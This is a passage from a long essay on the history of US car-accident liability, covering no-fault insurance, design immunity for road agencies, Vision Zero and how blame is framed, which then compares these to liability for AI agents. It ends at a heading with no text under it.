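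Suppose a driver runs a stop sign and hits a nurse's car. She sprains her neck, runs up $1,500 in medical bills and loses $800 in wages. In a state that still relies on fault, she claims against the driver's insurer. H. Laurence Ross, a sociologist who studied how insurers settled such claims, found in 1970 that they often paid three times the medical bills, which would give her $4,500. If her lawyer takes a third, she keeps $3,000, which covers her losses and leaves $700 for the pain.

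In a no-fault state with a $2,000 threshold, her own insurer pays the $2,300 fairly quickly. She doesn't need a lawyer, but she gets nothing for the pain. If she goes to five more physiotherapy sessions at $110 each, her bills reach $2,050 and she can also sue the other driver. By the same rule of thumb, her claim is worth a total of $6,150. Her own insurer has already paid $2,850 of that, so the other driver's insurer pays $3,300, and she keeps $2,200 after her lawyer takes a third.

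| | Paid for bills and wages | Left for pain, after the lawyer's fee |
|---|---|---|
| Fault state, $1,500 in bills | $2,300 | $700 |
| No-fault state, $1,500 in bills | $2,300 | $0 |
| No-fault state, $2,050 in bills | $2,850 | $2,200 |

The extra sessions cost her nothing and cost the two insurers $3,850. Her physiotherapist and her lawyer also gain, so none of them has a reason to stop at $1,950. A verbal threshold removes this incentive because five more appointments don't turn a sprained neck into a serious impairment, though lawyers can argue for years about what "serious" means.

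If the nurse had run the stop sign herself, she would still have received $2,300 in the no-fault state, but nothing from the other driver's insurer in the fault state.

It is uncertain how much people padded their claims. *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents* (Hammitt and Rolph, 1985) used insurers' claims data and found little sign of padding. Even modest thresholds halved the number of people who won money from the other driver, and the strictest kept out perhaps nine in ten. A 2010 study, also from RAND, concluded that monetary thresholds did encourage people to claim for more treatment. Inflation may explain some of the difference, since a fixed sum becomes easier to reach as medical prices rise.

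### The laws spread, then stopped

Massachusetts passed the first state no-fault law in 1970, and it took effect in January 1971. It was a cautious version, requiring only $2,000 of coverage per person according to *Compulsory No-Fault Medical Insurance for Automobile Owners*. Amendments to the final bill also made it hard for insurers to drop customers. An aide to Governor Francis Sargent complained to *Time* that his insurer would have to renew his policy even if he was convicted of manslaughter, got caught speeding ten times in a year and had seven serious accidents. Five large insurers, including Travelers and Aetna, threatened to leave the state. *Time* blamed the trial lawyers' lobby for the amendments and pointed out that lawyers would keep collecting their fees if the plan failed.

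Fifteen other states had followed by 1976. In Minnesota, consumer groups and part of the insurance industry supported the idea, according to Davies's *A No-fault History* (1998). In 1974 the U.S. Senate passed a bill that would have brought no-fault to every state, but the House never voted on it, and in 1976 the Senate sent a similar bill back to committee. No other state has adopted a no-fault law since. According to Engstrom's *An Alternative Explanation for No-Fault's Demise* (2012), no-fault went from seeming "inevitable" to supposedly dead within a decade.

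Nevada repealed its no-fault law at the end of the 1970s, and Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado later did the same. Pennsylvania dropped no-fault in 1984 and brought it back in 1990 as a "choice" system, which lets drivers decide whether to accept limits on their right to sue, usually for a lower premium. New Jersey and Kentucky also use this system. RAND's *How Would a "Choice" Auto Insurance Plan Affect the Insurance Costs* describes bills introduced in both houses of Congress in 1999 that would have offered this choice in every state that did not refuse it. Neither bill became law.

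Michigan's law, in force since October 1973, was the most generous. It required every driver to buy lifetime medical coverage with no dollar limit. In May 2019 Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed a bipartisan reform that let drivers choose less coverage and set a fee schedule for medical providers. *A Time for Reflection* (2025) records that many lawyers and scholars called the reform "the end of an era." Michigan's premiums are still among the highest in the country. The state is a useful check on the padding theory because it never had a monetary threshold for lawsuits, so people had little reason to run up bills in order to sue. Costs rose steeply anyway, probably because nothing limited treatment or, until 2019, what hospitals could charge car insurers for it.

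Florida has the opposite problem, because it requires only $10,000 of no-fault coverage. That figure has not changed since 1979, when it was worth about $45,000 in today's money. The legislature voted to repeal the system in 2021, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed the bill. He thought repeal might raise premiums and leave more drivers uninsured, according to Insurance Business' *Florida lawmakers revive effort to repeal no-fault auto insurance*. A new attempt would have required drivers to carry at least $25,000 of liability insurance for one person's injuries and $50,000 for several, according to Insurance Business' *Florida revisits no-fault repeal*. The Senate and House versions both died in committee on March 13, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FL S0522* (2026) and *FL H0769* (2026).

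### Why it cost more than promised

Supporters had promoted no-fault as cheaper insurance. According to Insurance Journal (2010), RAND found that injury costs were 12 percent higher under no-fault than under fault-based systems in 1987, and 73 percent higher in 2004.

RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* mainly blames medical costs. According to Gifford's summary, people in no-fault states used more care, especially from chiropractors and physical therapists, and their car insurance usually paid before their health insurance did. The expected savings on lawsuits also failed to appear, because insurers in no-fault states paid about the same share of victims' pain and suffering as insurers elsewhere.

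The 73 percent figure probably overstates the waste. If a car insurer pays a hospital bill that a health insurer would have paid in another state, car insurance costs rise but total spending does not. According to RAND's announcement, printed in Insurance Journal (2010), the study did not measure how much of the cost no-fault had shifted between insurers. *How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?* (2015) found that households spent 12 percent less on car insurance after their state repealed no-fault, but some of that saving may also be costs that moved to other insurers. Under no-fault, a larger share of injured people received payment, including those who had caused their own accidents, and they were paid sooner and were more satisfied.

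Meanwhile, fault and no-fault states were becoming more alike. In fault states, Ross found that adjusters in ordinary negligence cases mostly asked whether somebody had broken a traffic law, and that nearly everyone with provable losses recovered something. *Sunlight and Settlement Mills* (Engstrom 2011) describes law firms that advertise heavily, screen clients little and quickly settle large numbers of small claims with insurers, sometimes bundling weak claims with strong ones. So a state could get much of what Keeton and O'Connell wanted without passing a law, though clients of these firms still paid a lawyer's fee. In no-fault states, *Exit, Adversarialism, and the Stubborn Persistence of Tort* (Engstrom 2015) finds that claims kept returning to the courts, and that the no-fault programs themselves became slower and more combative and involved more lawyers.

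### Who gained and who lost

Trial lawyers had the clearest interest in stopping no-fault, and they did fairly well. In the states that adopted it, they lost the business from many small cases but could still bring the large ones that met the thresholds for suing. Most states never adopted it.

The most vocal consumer groups, at least, turned against no-fault insurance. In 1988 California voters rejected a no-fault measure backed by insurers and passed Proposition 103, which regulated insurance rates and was written by the consumer advocate Harvey Rosenfield. In 2005 Rosenfield went to Boston to urge Massachusetts to repeal no-fault. Claims Journal (2005) quotes his group's study, which called no-fault a "disaster" for consumers and a "bonanza" for insurers, and estimated that repeal would have saved Massachusetts drivers about $50 a year each. His group, later renamed Consumer Watchdog,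 had also criticized an earlier RAND report that predicted savings from no-fault. It objected that the report relied on claims that 34 insurers had closed during two weeks of 1987, a method that counts too many small claims and too few large ones. The critics turned out to be closer to the truth about cost than RAND's forecast was.

It is less clear that insurers profited much. They were split on no-fault from the start, and those who favored it hoped to save on legal costs. As costs rose, they had to charge more for coverage that customers had to buy and increasingly resented. Some insurers still oppose repeal in Florida, perhaps because they know what the present system costs them. No-fault more clearly benefited medical providers, who gained a new source of payment with fewer conditions, and careless drivers who hurt themselves.

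### Did drivers become more careless?

Drivers have less financial reason to be careful if they can't be sued for most injuries and their own medical bills are paid even when they cause the crash. Economists call this moral hazard, and the same objection applies to proposals to pay for AI harms without proof of fault. But drivers still have a strong reason to avoid crashes, because they can die in them, so we need data to tell whether removing the threat of a lawsuit makes any difference.

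In 1982 the economist Elisabeth Landes compared states' fatal accident rates before and after they adopted no-fault. According to a summary by the Cato Institute, she estimated that no-fault caused between 376 and 1,009 extra fatal accidents in the states that adopted it between 1971 and 1975. The estimated increase grew with the threshold, exceeding 10 percent at $1,500. O'Connell co-wrote a reply that called her study faulty. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reran her analysis with more years of data and found no increase. They said she had left out changes in speed limits, drinking ages and motorcycle helmet laws during the same decade.

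The Department of Transportation tried a simpler method. In *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance*, Gallo (1984) compared fatal accident rates per mile driven in the four years before and the four years after each of the sixteen no-fault laws, and did the same for the 34 other states over the same periods. Fatal accident rates fell almost everywhere, and the proportional declines in the two groups differed by only about 0.7 percent. For injury accidents the difference was about 1.5 percent. Georgia was the only no-fault state that stood out on fatal accidents, and its rate had fallen by more than the average.

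Gallo concluded that no-fault had no measurable effect, but with so few states and so much variation among them, his test could detect only a difference of about 7 percent or more. It could easily have missed a smaller increase in deaths.

Cohen and Dehejia later estimated an increase in road deaths of the same size, about 6 percent, which would be 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year if no-fault applied to the whole country. They used data for every state and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, so the simple before-and-after comparisons in earlier work mixed the effects of the two changes. To separate them, Cohen and Dehejia looked only at states and years in which drivers had to have insurance, and compared those with no-fault against those without. They also allowed for lasting differences between states,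 national trends, and factors such as unemployment and income.

They found a larger effect where the threshold for suing was higher, as one would expect if the limits on lawsuits were the cause. But when they looked only at the few years around each state's change of law, the estimate shrank and could have been due to chance. They reasonably attributed this to the smaller sample, but the result still depends on comparisons over long periods, when much else about the states changed.

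They also found that compulsory insurance laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of about 13 percent, and estimated that each point of reduction raised deaths by about 2 percent. People who had to buy insurance seem to have driven less carefully once they had it. This result looks weaker than the first, because their estimates of the laws' direct effect on deaths were positive or negative depending on the method. *On the Road Again* gives it some support, finding that between 1982 and 2006 deaths rose when states increased the minimum amount of insurance they required.

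Other studies are similarly divided. Two more found no significant effect of no-fault on deaths. *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) used data from 1968 to 1994, tried to account for the possibility that states with unusual accident records were more likely to adopt no-fault, and found higher death rates under it. Cohen and Dehejia's 6 percent is at the low end of its range. The larger and more careful studies tend to find some increase, and the null results mostly come from studies with too little data to rule one out. Even so, nearly all the evidence comes from sixteen states that changed their laws within about five years, during an oil crisis and the introduction of a new national speed limit, so no statistical method can tell us very much. A true effect of 2 or 3 percent would fit the evidence about as well as 6.

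### Quebec and New Zealand

No American state went as far as the Columbia committee wanted. Every state that adopted no-fault insurance still allowed lawsuits for serious injuries, so each had to set a threshold for suing and pay for both no-fault insurance and the courts.

New Zealand abolished almost all lawsuits for accidental injury in 1974, on the road or elsewhere. A public body pays for treatment and most of an injured person's lost wages, and charges on fuel and vehicle licenses fund the payments for road injuries. Quebec did the same for car accident injuries in 1978, leaving private insurers to cover damage to cars. Because injured people generally cannot sue, they have no reason to get extra physiotherapy to reach a threshold for suing.

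The fuller no-fault systems, however, look no better on deaths. Cohen and Dehejia cite one study that found more deaths after Quebec's change and another that found the same for no-fault in Australia and New Zealand. Quebec at first charged good and bad drivers the same premium, which made driving cheaper for the worst drivers, so some of its increase may have come from the pricing rather than the loss of lawsuits. A government can fix the pricing without bringing lawsuits back, and Quebec later began charging more to drivers with bad records.

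People in Quebec still cared who was to blame. The province's scheme pays drivers who cause crashes as well as the people they hit, and some victims' families campaigned for years against paying drunk drivers. Quebec's justice minister, Marc Bellemare, wanted to let victims sue drivers who had committed crimes. He resigned in 2004 after failing to change the law.

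## Why have road designers mostly escaped liability?

Car owners pay for crashes through their insurance, whether it is fault-based or no-fault. The governments that design the roads pay far less often, although a badly timed signal can cause a crash and a pole beside the road can make it fatal.

American states inherited sovereign immunity, the English rule that nobody could sue the king without his consent. Legislatures gave up much of it during the twentieth century. New York's legislature let people sue the state under the same rules that apply to a private person or company, and the state's cities already had a duty to keep their streets reasonably safe. So a driver hurt by a pothole that a city had neglected could usually sue, but in most of the country, a driver hurt by a street that the city built exactly as planned still usually cannot.

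### A traffic signal in Buffalo

On October 31, 1955, two cars collided at an intersection in Buffalo, and one of them jumped the curb and crushed Pauline Weiss against a fire hydrant. The traffic signal gave one street a green light four seconds after the other street's green ended, and her lawyers argued that four seconds was too short for the intersection to clear. The jury agreed, blaming the city and clearing both drivers.

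In *Weiss v. Fote* (1960), the New York Court of Appeals threw out the verdict against the city. Buffalo's Board of Safety had studied the traffic before choosing a four-second interval, and the signal had changed about 1.5 million times in three years with no evidence of another accident. Judge Fuld wrote that letting a jury overrule such a plan would put an expert decision "in inexpert hands". After that, anyone suing over a road plan in New York had to prove that officials had adopted it without adequate study or that it had no reasonable basis. Officials also had to review a plan if conditions changed or accidents began to happen. The court left the verdict for the drivers in place because Weiss's lawyers had in effect tried the case only against the city, so she recovered nothing.

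Most other states protect road plans through an exception for discretionary decisions. As the law professor Michael Lewyn (2019) explains in *The Negligence Law Revolution That Wasn't*, a city can be liable for an employee's carelessness but not for a bad policy decision. For example, the city could be liable if a crew forgot to put back a fallen stop sign, but not if the council had decided to spend the money elsewhere.

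### Design immunity in California

A California statute gives a government "design immunity" if the road's design caused the accident, an official with authority approved that design before construction, and substantial evidence supports its reasonableness. A judge decides whether the evidence is substantial, and the defense can succeed even if experts disagree about the design.

Jonathan Tansavatdi died on his bicycle in 2016 on a steep street in Rancho Palos Verdes. The bike lane stopped for one block, where the city had wanted parking for a park, and resumed after the next intersection. He rode straight from the right-turn lane and collided with an 80-foot truck that was turning right across his path. The city presented its approved plans and an engineer's opinion that they were reasonable, and the lower courts agreed that it was immune for leaving out the bike lane.

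But the California Supreme Court, in *Tansavatdi v. City of Rancho Palos Verdes* (2023), unanimously held that design immunity did not automatically defeat a claim that the city should have warned cyclists. The city argued that it was illogical to make it liable for failing to warn about a design it did not have to fix. The court replied that the legislature had not meant to let governments stay silent about dangers they knew of. Immunity can also expire. In *Baldwin v. State* (1972), the same court refused to protect a design that had become dangerous because physical conditions had changed since officials approved it.

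### The evidence a jury may not see

A victim who gets past immunity still has to prove that the road was dangerous and that the government knew. The best evidence is often in the government's own files, because states and counties that want federal money to fix dangerous roads must survey all their public roads and rank the hazards. In the 1970s, states complained that they were compiling evidence for people who wanted to sue them. In 1987 Congress barred courts from admitting such material in damages suits, and it later extended the rule to pretrial requests for documents and to data that agencies had collected from others.

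Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in July 1996 at an intersection in Pierce County, Washington. The county had already asked for federal money to improve the intersection and been turned down. A second request was pending when she died, and federal officials approved it three weeks later. Her husband asked for the intersection's accident records, and the county refused.

In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the federal rule but read it narrowly. Guillen could not get any accident reports the public works department had collected for its funding application, but he could ask the sheriff for the same reports, because the sheriff had written them for police work. So a family can usually prove that crashes happened, but it is harder to prove that the engineers had counted them and thought the place dangerous enough to need fixing.

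### Gerritsen Avenue

In December 2004, Louis Pascarella was driving at least 54 miles an hour on Gerritsen Avenue in Brooklyn, where the limit was 30, when he hit Anthony Turturro, a twelve-year-old riding his bicycle. Pascarella pleaded guilty to assault, and the boy's family sued Pascarella, the car's owner and the city.

Gerritsen Avenue was a straight, four-lane road that residents called a "racetrack" and had repeatedly complained about. New York Appellate Digest's *City Properly Held Liable for Accident Related to Speeding* (2016) reports that the city studied four times whether the road needed traffic control devices. The studies covered three intersections, and the city told the police about the speeding after each study, according to Streetsblog NYC's *State's Highest Court Holds NYC Liable for Injuries on Streets* (2017). But the city did not study speeding along the whole avenue,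 check whether the police had stopped it, or consider "traffic calming", which means changing the road itself so that people drive more slowly, for example with narrower lanes or raised crosswalks.

The family's expert admitted that speeding was mainly a police matter and that he had not studied which measures would have suited the avenue, according to *Tort Law*, a survey of New York decisions (Thater and Holmes, 2019). But he also testified that traffic engineers knew wide, straight roads encouraged speeding, and the city's own expert agreed that people generally drive faster on them.

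The jury assigned 10 percent of the fault to the boy, 50 percent to Pascarella and 40 percent to the city, according to Justia's *Turturro v. City of New York* (2016). The award was $20 million, 40 percent of which is $8 million.

The city appealed on two main grounds. It first argued that controlling speeders was police work, a "governmental" function for which a city is liable only if it owed the victim a special duty. The Court of Appeals held, six to one, that the claim concerned road design, which New York treats as "proprietary", like a landlord's upkeep of a building. The city also relied on *Weiss*, but that argument failed because the city had studied whether to install traffic control devices and never whether a different road design would slow drivers down. The court said it was not requiring cities to prevent all reckless driving, and it stressed the repeated complaints.

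The decision has not been the "game-changer" that a lawyer for crash victims called it. Lewyn reports that no case outside New York had relied on it by 2019, and a 2018 ruling in New York shows how narrow it is. A motorcyclist had died at a highway merge on Long Island, and the state produced a consultant's report that had examined the accident history and speeds there and found no problem. New York Appellate Digest (2018) records that the family's expert found no fault with the report, so the state was immune. Lewyn points out that a city that studies traffic calming and rejects it for plausible reasons is fairly safe from liability. The decision at least gives cities a reason to study their roads, and some studies will presumably persuade them to make changes.

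New York City had narrowed part of Gerritsen Avenue to three lanes in 2005, long before the verdict became final. The city proposed concrete islands and bike lanes a few years later and dropped them when residents objected.

### The manual and the wide road

Design manuals also protect engineers. The best known is the "Green Book", a design guide from the national association of state highway officials. In *Why Liability Concerns Should Not Prevent Pedestrian-Friendly Streets*, Lewyn (2008) writes that courts may rely on it to decide whether a design was negligent. California's statute goes further and protects a design that follows standards officials have already approved. An engineer can therefore easily defend a twelve-foot lane that the manual recommends, but may have to defend a ten-foot lane as a personal judgment.

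The law is less rigid than many engineers fear. Best Best & Krieger's *Design Immunity for Public Agencies Clarified by California Supreme Court* explains that California's immunity can cover a design that departs from the standards, even if the official who approved it did not know it departed from them. The fear still matters because the Green Book, Lewyn argues, has historically favored wide streets for fast traffic.

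Engineers had a good reason to build wide roads. A driver who drifts off a rural highway needs room to recover and no rigid pole in the way, which is the lesson of Haddon's matrix. But when engineers apply the same idea to city streets, drivers use the extra room to go faster. A car at 54 miles an hour has more than three times the kinetic energy of the same car at 30.

Streetsblog NYC's *Compelling Evidence That Wider Lanes Make City Streets More Dangerous* (2015) describes a study in which urban streets with lanes about 10.5 feet wide had the lowest rate of side-impact crashes. The study compared different streets, which may also differ in other ways, so its evidence is only suggestive. Wes Marshall, an engineering professor in Denver, argues more broadly in *Killed by a Traffic Engineer* (2024) that much of the profession's guidance has little science behind it, and that engineers build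 roads that invite mistakes and then blame the people who make them. Police will record the cause of such a crash as "speeding", and it will count toward figures like the 94 percent claim.

This does not excuse Pascarella, since other people drove more slowly on the same road, but comparative fault at least let the jury blame both his driving and the road.

### Are the protections justified?

Road agencies have three main defenses, and the strongest is about money. In a New York State court decision, a judge considered why a pedestrian signal on Newbridge Road had taken years to install. The signal cost $106,000, twice the average, and ranked no better than average on the state's priority list. The judge treated the ranking as an engineering decision of the kind *Weiss* protects. If juries could award millions for each project still on the list, officials would have reason to fix the places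 most likely to produce lawsuits, which may not be where most people die.

Carmakers fighting crashworthiness suits also argued that juries are bad at judging designs. Courts let juries second-guess General Motors' engineers anyway, so road engineers' expertise cannot be the whole reason for protecting them. A better reason is that a carmaker profits from its designs and can add the cost of claims to its prices, while voters can remove a government that builds bad roads, although this does little for a family if few voters care about its street.

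The argument about candor is plausible but hard to test. In *Guillen* the Court accepted that states would look harder for dangerous places if their findings could not be used against them. A legal digest from the National Academies offers some support. It reports that Ohio posts maps of its most hazardous locations online, so the public can read information that a jury may never see.

None of these arguments requires victims to bear the loss, because a government could protect its engineers from lawsuits and still compensate people injured on its roads, as New Zealand does through its accident scheme.

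### Sweden gives designers the responsibility

In October 1997, the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero by a large majority. The policy's long-term goal is that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the roads. Johansson (2008), in *Vision Zero*, a presentation for the Swedish Road Administration, called the old approach "blame the victims". Under the new one, road users must follow the rules, but the designers of the system always have ultimate responsibility for its design. In its own *Vision Zero*, Trafikverket, the agency that now runs Sweden's main roads, counts carmakers, legislators, transport companies and the police among the designers. In practice, Sweden put cable barriers down the middle of many rural roads, so a driver who drifted across the center hit a cable instead of an oncoming car.

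Sweden's Vision Zero policy did not make road designers pay damages. Victims did not need them to, because compulsory traffic insurance already paid injured people regardless of fault. Reformers did want designers to have a formal legal duty, but conflicting interests defeated the attempt to create one, which Belin and Tillgren trace from 1997 to 2009 in *Vision Zero. How a Policy Innovation is Dashed by Interest Conflicts*. Sweden also set up an inspectorate to supervise designers, but Bergfalk (2006) wrote in *Improving safety by supervision of system designers* that it had limited tools and no clear law behind it.

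Swedish road deaths fell anyway, from 541 in 1997 to 203 in 2025, according to Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025*. That is 1.9 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with about 12 in the United States. The European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* lists Sweden's rate as the lowest in the EU. Vision Zero does not account for all of this, since Sweden's roads were already among the safest in the world, Americans drive more, and deaths fell in most of Europe over the same years. Progress has also slowed. Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025) reports 213 deaths in 2024, against a target of no more than 133 in 2030.

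Sweden could assign responsibility this way because parliament could give its own road agency a goal and a budget. An American court needs a defendant who owed the victim a duty and broke it. Larsen could sue the company that designed, built and sold his steering shaft. For a street like Gerritsen Avenue, one body writes the manual, an engineer follows it, officials approve the plan, a council sets the budget and neighbors block the changes. All of them share responsibility, but each has a defense that the driver lacks. Firms could be similarly hard to hold liable when AI agents act through their systems.

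### American cities that adopted the name

New York became the first major American city to adopt Vision Zero in 2014, and many others followed. But a city's failure to meet the Vision Zero goal does not by itself give anyone a right to sue.

New York has a fairly good record under Vision Zero. Streetsblog USA's *Five Things to Learn from NYC's Decade of Vision Zero Successes* (2024) reports that traffic deaths were 16 percent lower in the program's first ten years than in the ten years before, and that pedestrian deaths fell 29 percent while the national figure rose 67 percent. Streetsblog USA's *Where Cities Are Investing Vision Zero Is Working* (2025) reports that Hoboken, New Jersey, had gone eight years without a traffic death by late 2025. Advocates chose these examples, and other cities have done worse. San Francisco adopted the policy in the same year as New York, but *SFMTA Report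 Shows Higher Number of Severe Crashes Now* (Rudick, 2026) found that it had more severe crashes than when it started. Austin cut serious injuries by 28 percent in 2025, but deaths rose slightly to 99, according to the City of Austin's *Severe crashes show downward trend in 2025*. Nationally, road deaths rose from 32,744 in 2014 to about 39,345 in 2024, according to GHSA's *'They Don't Return Home'* (2025).

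Advocates say the policy works where cities actually rebuild streets. Sweden's experience fits that explanation, though cities willing to rebuild probably differ in other ways.

New York's emphasis has partly moved back to the driver. The first of eight goals in the City of New York's *Vision Zero Reimagined* (2026) is to remove dangerous drivers from the streets, and safer street design is the fifth. The city has reason to focus on drivers, since nearly half of its traffic deaths involve one with no valid license, a past suspension or several convictions. It is also restarting stalled redesigns and lowering speed limits near schools. But in August, *Blood on the streets* (Kim, 2026) reported that at least 18 cyclists had died that year, up from 10 in the same period of 2025, and that safety groups were planning a "die-in" outside City Hall to demand more redesigned streets.

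## What moved the blame each time, and should the pattern repeat with AI?

Other places returned to blaming drivers before New York did. Peter Norton divides American thinking about road safety into four periods, and UNC gives rough dates for them. In the Safety First period, from the 1900s to the 1920s, people held drivers responsible for the safety of everyone on the street. In the Control period, which lasted until the 1960s, officials blamed reckless drivers, jaywalkers and badly designed roads. In the Crashworthiness period, from the 1960s to the 1980s, reformers focused on the car. In the Responsibility period, since the 1980s, they have kept the safer cars but again put more weight on how people drive.

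In *Four Paradigms* (2015), Norton warns historians against judging one period by the standards of another. His example is the 1920s, when safety meant slower cars. The people who signed Cincinnati's petition for speed governors were not tolerant of road deaths, but Americans of that decade can look extraordinarily tolerant to someone who expects them to have demanded what later reformers did, such as seat belts. The warning also applies to forecasts, since the remedies for AI harms that seem obvious now may later look like the habits of one decade.

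Norton invites other historians to change or replace his periods. Mikkonen, in *Paradigms of practice beyond traffic safety theories and models*, also finds four dominant ideas, but the earliest is that motor traffic was just horse traffic with a new kind of vehicle. Judge Powell took a similar view in 1907.

The four periods fit the history of blame better than the history of liability. Cardozo made carmakers liable for badly built parts in 1916, when the public was mostly angry at drivers, and the no-fault laws of the 1970s had little to do with crashworthiness. Americans also generally added responsible parties from one period to the next and seldom released the earlier ones. Victims could sue careless drivers in 1905, and in nearly every state they still can for any serious injury.

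### Four explanations

Organized interests explain the invention of jaywalking best. The car industry had money, statistics and a model ordinance, while pedestrians had no national organization. Interests also explain workers' compensation, which later served as the model for no-fault insurance. Abraham and Rabin (2018) write that it came about when the interests of labor and management aligned. According to Gifford, employers agreed because they expected the collapse of the courts' long-standing rule that an employer did not have to pay when one worker's mistake injured another, and they preferred small, predictable payments to jury awards.

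This explanation doesn't fit the years 1966 to 1968 well. In those years Congress and then the courts imposed new duties on carmakers, even though carmakers were as well organized as anyone and fought the 1966 Act until they saw they were losing. Trial lawyers and insurers were organized too, but when there are strong interest groups on both sides, we can't predict who will win just by knowing about them.

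A second explanation is that blame follows evidence of a safer design. It fits *Larsen*, which came after two decades of research on how people survive crashes. Streetsblog's *Bringing Auto Safety Standards Into the 21st Century* (2013) describes another case that fits, *Passwaters v. General Motors* (1972), a rare success for someone outside the car. A GM hubcap with protruding metal blades that spun with the wheel had injured a motorcycle passenger, and the court found that the blades endangered the public. The safer design, a hubcap without blades, was obvious even to a non-expert.

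But people often knew of a safer design and did nothing. Hugh DeHaven published his study of falls 26 years before *Larsen*, an inventor had patented a fender to scoop up pedestrians by 1909, and Cincinnati's voters rejected a speed governor that already existed. Evidence of a safer design seems almost necessary for a maker's duty, but it is far from sufficient.

The search for somebody able to pay explains the rules on car owners and compulsory insurance. Hyperdimensional argues more generally that tort law encourages people to sue the wealthiest plausible defendant instead of the most culpable one. But ability to pay isn't the only factor. Cities and states design the roads and can raise taxes, so they would otherwise pay for a large share of crashes, but legislatures and courts have mostly protected them. Ability to pay also doesn't explain why blame shifted to jaywalkers, since pedestrians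 had no money.

The last explanation is about how people described and measured the risk. Jameson Wetmore argues in *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004) that whoever controlled the definition of the risk had an advantage in deciding the remedy and who was responsible for it. If the risk is defined as crashes, the remedy is better drivers, but if it is defined as injuries, the remedy may be better cars.

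Statistics worked in a similar way. Streetsblog's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter-of-Fact* summarizes research by the sociologist Itai Vardi, who found that the car industry disliked raw death counts and wanted rates. In 1924 Hoover's safety conference adopted the carmakers' preferred measure, deaths per vehicle, and federal agencies later favored deaths per mile. Between 1965 and 1972, annual deaths rose while deaths per mile fell. Both measures are accurate, but the rate shows whether a mile of driving became safer, while the count shows how many people died on the roads. Judging by the rate, NHTSA called 1992 "a very good year for traffic safety", though 39,250 people died in it. AI companies will face the same choice between reporting harms per task and reporting total harms.

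Changes in wording don't explain the move to no-fault insurance well. Sixteen states stopped considering fault for most small injuries because of the cost of claims, and people went on blaming bad drivers. Quebec's liability rules changed completely, but families still wanted drunk drivers to pay.

### Does the wording of a crash report change who gets blamed?

Planning researcher Tara Goddard and three colleagues tested this in 2019 with 999 readers. Each person read one of three short news stories about the same invented crash, in which a driver killed a 46-year-old man who was crossing a street. BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023) reproduces the material.

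The first story followed common newspaper practice. Its headline was "Pedestrian struck and killed on east side," and it called the event an accident and mentioned the man's dark clothing. The second began "Driver hits, kills pedestrian on east side" and left out the clothing. The third added that this was the city's eighth pedestrian death of the year and that three pedestrians had died on the same stretch of road, which had fast traffic and poor lighting. Readers of the second, driver-focused story put 30 percent less blame on the victim than readers of the first. The context added in the third increased support for sidewalks, crosswalks and lower speeds.

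A German replication with 1,537 readers, by von Schneidemesser and Caviola, in *Language Matters* (2025), asked people to divide 100 percent of the responsibility. These were the average shares:

| Story | Pedestrian | Driver | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | 48.9% | 43.5% | 7.5% |
| Driver-focused wording | 44.4% | 48.1% | 7.5% |
| Driver-focused, with context | 33.2% | 54.8% | 12.0% |

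Rewording alone cut the pedestrian's share of the blame by about 9 percent, much less than in the American study. One likely reason is that the American researchers also removed a factual detail, the dark clothing. German newspapers seldom mention such details, so the German story had none to remove.

The third German story accounted for most of the shift in blame, and it too changed the facts. Readers learned that there was no crossing nearby and that police had often measured drivers speeding there. The story also left out the statement that the driver had overlooked the man. Given those changes, it was reasonable to blame the driver more. Readers of this story also favored harsher punishment, with 49 percent saying the driver should lose his license, compared with 30 percent of those who read the usual wording. Support for redesigning the street rose only from 67 to 73 percent, a difference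 that could be due to chance.

The wording of a story can shift blame a little and the choice of facts can shift it a lot, at least for a few minutes after reading. That fits the 1920s fairly well, when the carmakers' Chamber gave reporters a new word and also sent them conclusions about who had been at fault.

### Gifford's model

Gifford gives a more systematic account of why a new technology changes accident law. He considers how often the technology injures people, how badly, how hard it is for victims to prove their claims, and how useful society thinks the technology is. Together, these factors push courts and legislatures toward negligence, strict liability, or a no-fault scheme with limited payments.

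The first three factors determine how much money is at stake. Suppose a technology injures 10,000 people a year and the average claim is worth $50,000. If one victim in ten can prove a case, the companies responsible owe $50 million a year. If half can, they owe $250 million. When proof is hard, pressure grows to drop the fault requirement. Strict liability is more likely to replace it if each claim is large, and a no-fault scheme is more likely if claims are small compared with the cost of proving them. The more useful a technology is, the more pressure there is to keep the fault requirement or cap what victims receive.

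The model fits workers' compensation, which 43 states adopted between 1911 and 1921. Factory injuries were frequent and an employer's negligence was hard to prove, but legislators valued the factories and so limited the payments. The model's weakness, which Gifford acknowledges, is that more frequent or more severe injuries can lead to either more liability or less. Nineteenth-century judges, for example, responded to the toll of railroad accidents by making it harder to sue the railroads. Gifford also accepts that weighing the factors is a political choice. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what people will argue about than for predicting who will win.

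The answer for AI agents is mixed. Several companies may have contributed to one mistake, which makes proof difficult and points away from fault-based liability. But many people find the technology useful, which points toward fault-based liability.

### Who corresponds to whom?

Car crashes still produce most American tort claims and about three-quarters of the money paid on them, according to Gifford. American lawyers and judges therefore know the rules for car crashes better than any others, and they will probably apply them to AI agents whether or not the comparison is a good one.

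| With cars | With AI agents | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | User, the person who gives the agent a task | The user does not control each step |
| Owner | Deployer, the business that puts the agent to work | The deployer often sets the agent's instructions and limits |
| Carmaker | Developer, the company that builds the AI model | The developer can often change the model after release |
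| Road agency | Infrastructure provider, such as a cloud host, payment network or website that the agent uses | Usually a private company, with no government immunity |
| Pedestrian | Outsider, someone harmed who never used the agent | May never learn that an agent was involved |

The first row is the weakest comparison. Someone who asks an AI agent to book a trip is less like a driver than like a car owner who sends a chauffeur on an errand. On that view the agent is the driver, which creates a problem that courts never faced with cars. Even Florida's rule made the owner pay only if the driver had been negligent, and the law attributes negligence to people, not to AI agents.

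### Five predictions

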